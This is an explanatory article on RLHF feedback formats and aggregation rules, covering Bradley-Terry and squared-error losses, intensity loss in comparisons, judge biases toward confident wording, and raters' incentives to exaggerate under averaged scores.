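# Ratings, Comparisons, Rankings and Budgeted Scores: Which Feedback Formats Resist Exaggeration

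## Four ways to ask people which answer is better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Chatbot developers use it for questions that no automatic check can settle, such as whether an explanation is clear, a refusal is too curt, or a poem is good. People can score each answer, choose between two, rank several, or divide a fixed number of points among them. The choice of format matters because someone who wants to sway the result can report a stronger opinion than they hold, a familiar problem in elections and online reviews. How much this exaggeration achieves depends on the format and on the rule that combines the reports.

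### From a judgment to a trained model

Developers sample several answers to each of a set of prompts from the language model they want to improve. Raters then judge the answers. A rater can be a paid annotator, a user, a voter, or another AI model. The developers use these judgments to fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the same process and ask how it should incorporate the judgments of people who disagree.

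The reward model learns from raters' judgments of a limited sample of answers, then scores every answer the language model produces in training. Raters never see most of those answers, so any bias in their judgments affects far more answers than the ones they judged.

An aggregation rule is the procedure that combines many raters' reports into one score. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats aggregation as a separate step, with majority vote as one option. Often nobody chooses a rule, and the loss function (the formula that measures how badly the reward model's numbers fit the raters' reports) determines how the reports are combined. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, therefore call loss functions implicit aggregation rules. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the score produced by pooling comparisons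 is not a neutral "human preference", because it depends on which pairs people saw and on the loss function.

### One prompt, four records

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who wants to raise the rent by 20%. The chatbot writes three answers. Answer A includes a draft letter and explains how to check whether local law caps the increase. Answer B gives the same legal advice without the letter. Answer C tells the user to stop paying rent. One rater thinks A is a little better than B, and C is far worse than either.

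| Format | What the rater does | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Likert rating | Scores each answer from 1 to 5 | A: 5, B: 4, C: 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two answers, three times | A over B, A over C, B over C |
| Ranking | Puts all three in order | A, then B, then C |
| Budgeted score | Divides 10 points among the answers | A: 6, B: 4, C: 0 |

A Likert rating is a score on a short fixed scale, given to one answer at a time. The scores are independent, so a generous rater could give every answer a 5. A comparison records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, sometimes with a strength label such as "slightly" or "significantly" better. A ranking of three answers holds the same information as three consistent comparisons, and a ranking of four is equivalent to six. With a budgeted score, the rater divides a fixed number of points among the answers,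 so raising A from 6 points to 8 means taking 2 points from another answer, in this case B.

These records differ in how much they show about intensity, which is how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. Ratings and budgeted scores are cardinal feedback, because their numbers are meant to show intensity. In the table, both put a wider gap between B and C than between A and B. Plain comparisons and rankings are ordinal feedback and record only order, so they would look the same if the rater had thought B nearly as bad as C. A strength label adds some information about intensity to a comparison.

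"Likert rating" here always means a score for one answer. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that annotators often compare two answers on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which practitioners also call a Likert scale. The annotator enters a single integer, as in a rating, but the integer compares two answers.

### What training does with each record

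For comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It treats the chance that a rater prefers A to B as a function of the difference between the two answers' rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

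loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model currently gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is about 73%. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two rewards closer together or reverses them. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the rater chooses.

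The fitted gap depends on how often raters choose A. If 73 out of 100 raters choose it, the average loss is lowest at a gap of ln(73/27), or about 1. The calculation doesn't include how strongly any of them preferred A. The rewards also have no natural zero, since adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, cautions against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

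Ratings allow a more direct approach. The reward model predicts the rating, and a common loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − rating)²

If the model predicts 3.2 for answer B and the rater gave it a 4, the squared-error loss is 0.64. If the rater had given it a 1, the loss would be 4.84, so ratings far from the prediction affect the model much more than ratings close to it. If two raters disagree about the same answer, one giving it a 5 and the other a 2, a prediction of 3 or 4 gives a total loss of 5, while 3.5 gives 4.5, the lowest possible. The mean always minimizes total squared error, so a developer who uses this loss is aggregating ratings by averaging them, and a rater can shift the average by exaggerating. The Bradley-Terry loss also implies an aggregation rule, which is close to an old voting method called the Borda count.

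### Three sources of extreme data

Forty ratings for one answer, split evenly between 1s and 5s, could have arisen in at least three quite different ways.

The raters may simply feel that strongly, for example because the answer takes a side on a divisive question. Or the raters may be self-selected. If two hundred people read the answer and most thought it middling, but only the forty with strong views rated it, the ratings are honest but give a poor picture of the readership. The remaining possibility is strategic exaggeration, in which raters who think the answer deserves a 2 or a 4 enter 1 or 5 to move the combined result their way. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks an answer is worth 3 out of 10 but enters 0 to offset the higher scores expected from others.

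Many 1s and 5s are only weak evidence of exaggeration, because the data look the same in all three cases. Changing the conditions can separate them. Requiring everyone who read the answer to rate it will add middle ratings if self-selection had kept them out, but not if readers feel strongly. If raters lose their influence on the result, or the rules keep them from gaining by overstating, strategic exaggeration should decrease while honest extreme ratings remain. Real data will usually be a mixture, because people with strong feelings are also more likely to leave a rating and to care about the outcome.

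### Who has a reason to exaggerate

Raters exaggerate strategically only if they care how the trained model behaves and think their reports can change it. Paid annotators seldom have that stake. As Lambert describes, the buyer and supplier of the data agree on long, detailed instructions, and the annotator's job is to apply them. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers screened applicants partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' own, and Coyne reports a soft cut-off at 75%. An annotator in that position risks losing work by inflating scores and gains nothing from a model that behaves differently. Paid data has other faults, which can arise without any motive to mislead. Annotators work under time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

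Users are in a different position because they live with the result. Many applications show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or ask users to choose between two answers, and Lambert notes that companies may train on these clicks or only use them to evaluate models. Someone who wants fewer refusals has a reason to vote down every refusal, even the sensible ones. Any single user probably has little reason to do this, since there are many other users and a click may not train anything. An organised interest group or a person with many accounts has more to gain. Conitzer and colleagues raise the danger of people voting more than once over the internet, where ideally the voting rule gives them no advantage from doing so.

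The motive to exaggerate is clearest when a developer consults the public on how a model should behave, because participants who expect to influence the model can gain from overstating their views. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered public preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a list of principles and fine-tuned a language model to follow it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four answers to each of a series of contested prompts. The company then announced that it would change its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, in response to some of the disagreements this revealed.

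The same people also gave cardinal feedback. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report in *CoVal* that participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, with the size of the number showing how much they cared, and could add their own criteria. One score built from this data weights each criterion by its mean rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only the person who added a criterion rated it, so a participant who gives their own criterion a 10 adds as much weight (10 × 1) as sixteen people who give another criterion an average of 5 (5 × 2). The OpenAI team offers the score as a diagnostic of how models behave. If it were used in training, the obvious way to gain extra influence would be to add a criterion and rate it 10.

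Coyne sorts these cases by the role raters are meant to play. In the first, raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, as in InstructGPT. In the second, they provide independent evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant in this group because the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. In the third, raters have some authority of their own, as a representative "mini-legislature" whose decisions partly bind the developer.

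The effect of an exaggerated score depends on the rater's role. When raters extend the designers' judgment, it is a mistake that the designers may overrule. When raters supply evidence about a community's views, it distorts what the developer wants to measure. Raters with authority are the most like voters and have the same reasons to misreport their preferences. They are also the hardest to check. Coyne argues that developers should not test these raters against the designers' labels or against each other, because a representative group ought to disagree. The checks most likely to expose inflated scores are therefore unsuitable for the raters with the strongest motive to inflate them, so developers have to rely on the format and the aggregation rule to limit the damage.

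### What developers use now

Comparisons are the most common format. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer and keeps ratings separately. This often discards what annotators recorded about how strongly they preferred an answer. For example, Anthropic's early work used an 8-point comparison scale but trained the reward model only on which answer won.

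NVIDIA has published more detail than most, and its recent pipelines rely more heavily on cardinal scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training data in which each answer has a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and each pair has a comparison score from 1 (the first answer is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing before it scores, to reproduce these numbers. The training penalised absolute error, which is smallest at the median of the reported scores, so a stray extreme score influences the model less than it would under squared error.

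That judge then scored sixteen answers per prompt, arranged in a ring so that each was compared only with its two neighbours. This takes 16 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120. An answer's basic reward was the average of its helpfulness scores from its two comparisons, and the comparison score broke ties. If two answers both received a 4 and the comparison score was 2, the first moved up to 5.5 and the second down to 2.5. In this design the stated strength of a preference directly affects the reward, so any habit of exaggeration in the human scores can pass through the judge to the model in training.

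NVIDIA's teams have since varied the arrangement. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), they compared every pair of sampled answers. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), they compared each answer with a fixed one from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B-it, and averaged scores on separate criteria instead of using one overall score. Other developers have also moved towards explicit criteria, or rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though they are often only partly documented. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

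Neither Lambert nor Conitzer and colleagues list budgeted scores, which give each rater a fixed number of points to distribute. As alternatives to comparison, Lambert lists thumbs up or down, marks on particular words, and written critiques. Conitzer and colleagues give a longer list that includes approval votes, partial rankings and imprecise ratings such as "between 7 and 9".

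## What each format records when raters answer honestly

Comparisons and rankings don't ask people how strongly they feel. That is the simplest defence against exaggeration, but it loses information even when no rater is trying to sway the result. How much it loses depends on how well the numbers people give measure what they think, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Two developers, identical comparisons

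The clearest argument for collecting preference intensity is a short proof in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). The proof relies on the fact that raters judge answers one prompt at a time, while a developer has to choose a whole model, which will do better on some prompts and worse on others.

Two models might differ on only two prompts. Model 1 answers a question about drug doses correctly, where Model 2 makes a dangerous mistake, but Model 2 writes a slightly better wedding toast. A developer who runs a health service might value the better dosage answer at 100 and the better toast at 1, and so prefer Model 1. The developer of a speechwriting app, whose users hardly ever ask about medicine, might value the dosage answer at 1 and the toast at 5, and so prefer Model 2. Yet the two developers agree on every comparison, since both think Model 1 gives the better dosage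 answer and Model 2 writes the better toast.

A training algorithm that receives only comparisons gets the same data from both developers, so it returns the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the developers would agree on those too. The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it covers RLHF as well as newer methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

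The result shows that no method can always find the best model, but it doesn't show how often a method will miss it. It matters only when training has to trade one prompt off against another, since a model with the better answer to both prompts would suit both developers. Whitfill and Slocum found signs of such trade-offs. They followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell.

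A win rate measures how consistently people pick an answer, which can be very different from how much better they think it is. The Bradley-Terry model nevertheless turns a higher win rate into a larger reward gap. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both pairs would have win rates close to 100%, so Bradley-Terry would give them about the same gap. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the reward model has to infer the win rate from similar pairs.

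### Asking raters for a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring the strength of a preference in money. The rater picks the better of two answers and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, which economists call willingness to pay. Unlike Likert ratings, these amounts have a meaningful scale. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar (at least for small sums), but an answer rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as an answer rated 1.

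Training then fits the reward gap to the stated price, w:

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

Two examples from the paper show how this differs from training on plain comparisons. One rater put a price of 6.34 on replacing an answer that was only a spreadsheet error message with a proper list of data structures. The price of a somewhat fuller and more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was 0.13. If the reward model's current gap is 2 for both pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.13 for each, and training pushes both gaps wider with the same small force. With prices, the loss is 18.8 for the first pair and 3.5 for the second, and training widens the first gap and narrows the second. If the data cover every prompt and answer, and utility is linear in money, this method always finds the developer's preferred model among those that training can reach.

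The dataset contains more than 25,000 of these judgments, on answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, produced all of it. They reported that adding a price made each judgment take only 6–10% longer. The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum defend this with a 2005 meta-analysis from environmental economics, which they read as showing that stated and real payments are broadly similar, but they did not test whether this holds for chatbot answers. For some of the data, raters didn't use money and instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

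The data makes it hard to tell whether the prices are good measurements. No two raters judged the same pair in the training set, and raters agreed about 67% of the time on a small separate set. A model fitted to the prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than a model fitted to comparisons. This suggests that the prices aren't pure noise, but the test favours the first model because it was trained to predict prices.

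Three experiments compare ordinary DPO with a cardinal version that uses the prices. In the first and most direct, Whitfill and Slocum took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough that a rater could say which model they preferred overall. The same rater gave comparisons and prices for each prompt, and each training method then used those to choose between the models. The cardinal version chose the model the rater preferred in 90.27% of 401 trials, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.29%.

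The two methods made the same choice in 353 of those trials, so comparisons alone were usually enough. In the other 48, the cardinal version was right 44 times and ordinary DPO 16 times. Some of these trials count as correct for both because the rater had no preference between the models. Ordinary DPO gives every comparison equal weight, so it tends to go wrong when one large improvement competes with two small ones. The result may slightly overstate the cardinal method's advantage, since the researchers piloted several designs and expanded the one that had looked promising.

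The second experiment simulated raters with an existing reward model, whose scores were treated as the truth. The simulated raters gave either the exact gap between two answers' scores or only the winner. Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, achieved a mean reward 50% higher when trained on the gaps than when trained on the winners. It also did better after 2,000 steps of training on the gaps than after more than 14,000 steps on the winners. This is close to a best case for cardinal feedback, because the simulated raters reported the size of each gap without error.

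The third experiment applied the same training to the real prices, and the gains were much smaller.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

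Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests that measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's. An increase from 3.8% to 5.9% is large in relative terms, but both models lost almost every time. On held-out pairs, neither was much more accurate than chance. Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for this experiment, and the accuracy figures varied widely with how closely the model had to stay to its starting point. The pattern across the rows is more informative than any single row. The cardinal version did better on the pairs that raters cared about and on differences of substance, while ordinary DPO did much better on style.

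### When raters want different things

The impossibility proof concerns a single developer with one consistent preference. Whitfill and Slocum say in a footnote that they are not trying to combine many people's views. With many raters, comparisons lose information even on a single prompt with two answers.

Imagine 100 users and two answers, A and B. Each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. Twenty users find A extremely useful (utility 1) and B useless (utility 0). The other eighty slightly prefer B (utility 0.1) to A (utility 0). Average utility is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B, so A is two and a half times as good for the population.

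Now suppose each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(β × (u(A) − u(B)))

The parameter β sets how reliably choices follow utility. If β is 5, the twenty enthusiasts choose A 99.3% of the time, and the other eighty choose it 37.8% of the time. The overall win rate for A is 0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8%, which is almost exactly 50%. A population indifferent between A and B would produce the same win rate. So would one in which twenty people love B and eighty slightly prefer A, even though B is then the better choice.

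This happens because σ is S-shaped. An enthusiast's utility gap is ten times as large as a mild user's, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from one half. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that win rates would reveal which answer has the higher average utility if choice probabilities rose linearly with the utility gap. With any other curve, two populations can have identical win rates but different average utilities. More comparisons of the same kind would only estimate the same 50% win rate more precisely.

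Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this can cost. Their measure is distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a rule delivers. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case, users get half of what they could have had. If each rater contributes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

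(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about β/2 when β is large. The proof uses a population much like the one above, with a small group that loves one answer and a large group that slightly prefers the rest, balanced so that every win rate is one half. The comparisons then contain no clue about which answer the small group loves, and a rule can only guess.

RLHF does worse than this minimum. If nothing limits how far training can move the language model, RLHF chooses the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of this choice is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the expression above. The table gives values for three levels of β.

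| β | How often a rater picks the better answer when the utility gap is 1 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF with no limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion rises as raters become more reliable. An unreliable rater makes more mistakes on close calls than on clear ones, so the pattern of mistakes shows how large the gaps between answers are. That information is lost when a rater never makes a mistake, because they pick the better answer whatever the size of the gap.

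In practice, developers limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point, and under this constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three answers. A large majority loves C and has a little use for A, while a tiny minority loves B. Most of the comparisons are between C and either A or B. Both usually lose to C, but B wins slightly more often because its few supporters almost always choose it. The reward model therefore scores B above A, though A has far higher average utility. This does no harm if the model can be trained to answer C. But if the starting model hardly ever writes C and training must keep it close to that starting point, training can only shift it between A and B, and the reward model's scores shift it toward B.

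If the pairs that raters see are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. The same problem affects leaderboards that fit a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, which can skew a ranking.

Nash learning from human feedback uses a different aggregation rule. Instead of computing a reward score, it looks for a model whose answers people would prefer to those of any other permitted model at least half the time. Its distortion equals the theoretical minimum, with or without the constraint. RLHF's aggregation rule therefore accounts only for its distortion above that minimum, which the feedback format makes unavoidable.

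These are worst cases, and real populations may lose much less. The argument also assumes that one person's utility of 1 is comparable to another's, and cardinal feedback requires a similar assumption. Whitfill and Slocum, for example, suggest dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth and in how people use money, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care.

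### Recovering part of the intensity

Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in the population, if those preferences meet some structural conditions. With only one comparison each, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly into two opposed camps. With two, correlations between each person's answers reveal the camps. A developer could then pursue goals other than the highest average, such as avoiding answers that one camp hates.

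Response time also hints at how strong a preference is, because people tend to decide faster when the difference is large. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a training method that uses response times alongside comparisons, which recovered the underlying utility differences and predicted held-out choices more accurately than a plain Bradley-Terry model. Developers can also ask raters directly whether a preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats this as a yes-or-no question about whether the utility gap exceeds a threshold, and notes that it is often easier to answer than a request for an exact number.

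A finer rating scale is the most familiar option. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic management, that each have 60% approval. Yes-or-no answers would look the same for both, while a finer scale would probably show opinions on abortion bunched at the two ends.

They also tested how much a longer scale helps when only a few people respond. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted the same responses into 5-point and yes-or-no versions. They then used answers from up to 20 workers to predict the spread of answers among the other 19. They compared a trained predictor with a method that essentially counted the answers and pulled the result towards a prior guess. The two performed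 about equally well on yes-or-no data. To reach the same accuracy as the counting method, the trained predictor needed about 44% fewer people on the 5-point scale and about 54% fewer on the 11-point scale.

This is because counting discards detail. To estimate how many people would answer 3 or lower, it uses only whether each response is above 3, so it treats a 4 and a 10 the same. A trained predictor can use the difference, so extra points on a scale are more useful to a developer whose aggregation rule can exploit them. The study covered survey opinions, so it doesn't show that finer scales produce better chatbots, though Kagrecha and colleagues cite earlier reinforcement learning work in which 3-point and 11-point scales outperformed binary feedback.

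### Are ratings good measurements?

A rating is a useful measure of intensity only if a 4 means roughly the same thing each time. But raters apply different standards. One may give a 4 to anything competent, while another reserves it for excellent work. In a mathematical analysis, *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that even when raters make no errors, a coarse scale with unknown cut-offs makes ordering items from ratings less efficient than ordering them from comparisons.

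*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings and comparisons of the same answers disagreed in nearly 60% of cases. Raters scored single answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, on a scale of 1 to 7, and separately compared pairs of those answers, with "equal" as an option. The two formats disagreed if, for example, the first answer in a pair had the higher score but the direct comparison didn't favour it. The result held both for people, who made 500 comparisons, and for GPT-3.5, which made 42,000.

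The headline figure overstates the conflict. In most mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, which is common when scores are whole numbers. The two formats picked opposite winners in only about 14% of the human comparisons and 9% of GPT-3.5's. Still, among the pairs that humans judged and both formats gave a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time, compared with half for random guessing.

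Part of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others only about 63% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. But the format also seems to change what people pay attention to. In one case, raters who compared two answers chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while raters who scored the denser answer by itself marked it down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

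The feedback format also affected the systems trained on it. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They had people compare these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. Picks from the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time, picks from the rating-trained model 39.2%, and answers chosen at random 33.9%. When people instead scored answers one at a time, the rating-trained model's picks did very slightly better. A developer who tests a system with only one format may therefore overrate training data collected in that format.

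Later studies, mostly of AI judges, suggest two reasons for the conflict. One is that the rating scale is coarse. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the 1-to-5 scores of Llama-3.1-70B conflicted with its own comparisons in 23% of pairs. Two answers of different quality often both received a 4. Conflicts fell to 15% when the researchers used a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it.

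The other reason is that many answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges on an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from the same model. GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78% of the easy pairs but only 42% of the hard ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreed on 69% and 33%. The hard set is the better guide to training, where a judge usually chooses between several attempts by one model.

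Both ratings and comparisons can be unstable, so none of this proves that the ratings are at fault. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that AI judges' ratings cluster near the top of the scale and often tie, and that at least one in five differs from the score the same judge most often gives the same answer. On the hard set used by Feng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on a quarter of the pairs when the two answers swapped places. When different people judged the two orders, their verdicts were inconsistent for a third of the pairs.

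### How a comparison can magnify a small difference

To find out which format is at fault, researchers need answers whose relative quality they already know. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, created some by writing prompts with three formatting rules that software can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. They had GPT-4 rewrite answers that followed all three rules to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering while still following the rules. They told the judges to assess only whether an answer followed the rules, so each original and its rewrite deserved a tie.

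Four open-weight AI judges, from the Llama and Qwen families, gave the two versions equal scores 85–93% of the time. When they compared the two directly, they declared a tie only 2–7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties.

Equal scores might just mean that the judges' ratings were too coarse to show a difference. To check this, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all three rules with another that broke one, two or all of them. When the style was unchanged, judges usually identified the better answer in both formats. When the researchers made the rule-breaking answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of ratings hardly changed.

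They then repeated the test on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations with existing answers from six models. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts, and asked again. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, and in about 9% of cases when the researchers inferred its preference from separate scores. The rates were similar for all three styles and for judges with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Assertive rewrites also moved some of the lowest-ranked models sharply up a leaderboard based on comparisons, and had less effect on one based on scores.

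The MT-Bench result is weaker evidence than the formatting test, because open-ended answers have no agreed measure of quality and some users may prefer a confident tone. The study also included no human judges. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that comparisons are always more accurate when the two formats conflict.

The likely mechanism is that a comparison records even a slight preference as a win. Suppose a judge considers two answers equally good, except that a confident tone makes one seem slightly better. Scored separately, they might get 5.0 and 5.1 out of 7, which round to a tie. In a comparison, the judge has nothing else to separate them and will pick the more confident one. The record then shows the same win as if the other answer had contained a dangerous error. Adding a strength label to the comparison could show that the win was slight.

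More data corrects this only if the judge is inconsistent. If a slight advantage in tone wins 52% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits a small gap of 0.08. But AI judges can be very consistent about small differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each. The average gap between the answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Some comparisons were close to coin flips, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair, but for the typical pair the figure was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other.

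An answer that wins 96% of the time gets a Bradley-Terry gap of ln(96/4), or about 3.2. That is more than three times the gap for an answer that wins 73% of the time, even if the judge cared little about the difference. The scores may understate the true differences here, because both answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for their scores to differ. Even so, if a confident tone caused those wins, the reward model can learn to reward that tone wherever it appears. Training would then push the language model towards sounding confident as strongly as towards fixing a serious mistake, if the fix wins equally often.

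## Rating scales: why exaggeration pays when scores are averaged

A rating lets someone record that a preference is slight, which a plain comparison can't do. But when a developer averages ratings, a rater who wants to sway the result has little reason to report a slight preference accurately, because every extra point moves the mean by the same amount and there is no penalty for exaggerating.

### The best report when scores are averaged

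Suppose three raters score an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third rater honestly reports 3, the mean is 5. Reporting 0 lowers the mean to 4, which is closer to the 3 they think is right. Conitzer and colleagues use this example to show what strategic voting might look like in RLHF. They point out that the median is 6 in both cases, so the third rater would gain nothing by exaggerating if the developer used the median.

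The third rater would go lower if the scale allowed it. For the mean to be 3, the three scores have to add up to 9, but the other two already add up to 12. The third score would have to be −3, and 0 is as close as the rater can get. In general, if n raters score an answer and one of them wants the mean to be as close as possible to some ideal score, that rater's best report is

best report = n × ideal − sum of the other scores

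If the result falls outside the scale, the best report is the nearest endpoint. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, derive a version of the same formula in which some people's votes can count more than others'.

With two other scores of 6, the formula gives these reports:

| Third rater's honest view | Best report | Resulting mean |
|---|---|---|
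| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 8 | 10 | 7.3 |

A rater who wants the mean to match their own view reports honestly only if they agree with the others' average. If there are three raters and the other two average 6, a rater who thinks the answer deserves a 7 has to report a 9 to bring the mean up to 7. With n raters, the best exaggeration is n − 1 times the gap between the rater's own view and the average of the other scores, as far as the scale allows. In a panel of eleven, a rater who disagrees by one point would have to exaggerate by ten.

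A larger panel gives each rater less influence, because changing a score from 0 to 10 moves the mean by only 10/n points. But it also makes an extreme report the best choice for more of the raters. A rater's best report is strictly between 0 and 10 only if their view falls within a band 10/n points wide, which is a third of the scale with three raters and a hundredth with a hundred.

Raters need to know the other scores to work out the exact best report, and they seldom do. Choosing an extreme score takes much less information. A rater who thinks an answer deserves a 2 and is fairly sure the mean will be around 5 can report 0 without doing any arithmetic.

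### When every rater exaggerates

The other raters can use the formula too, so each rater's best report depends on the others' strategic reports. The reports form a Nash equilibrium when no rater can gain by changing only their own. Suppose five raters think an answer deserves 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. They report honestly in the first round. In each later round, they all revise their reports at the same time in response to the previous round's scores.

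| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5.4 |
| After one revision | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 4.6 |
| After two revisions | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |

After the second revision, no rater wants to change their score. The first two would like a lower mean and the last two a higher one, but all four are already at the ends of the scale. The middle rater has exactly the mean they wanted. Their score is also honest, but only because the two 0s and two 10s happen to average 5.

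Renault and Trannoy prove that this kind of game always has an equilibrium and that the equilibrium mean is unique. Everyone whose view differs from that mean reports 0 or 10. The paper also gives a shortcut for finding the mean. With five equally weighted raters, it is the median of their five views and the four evenly spaced points 2, 4, 6 and 8. Here the sorted list is 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, so the mean is 5.

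Sometimes nobody reports a middle score. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) gives an example with five people whose views, on a 0 to 10 scale, are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5. In equilibrium they report 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The mean is 4, close to the honest mean of 3.9.

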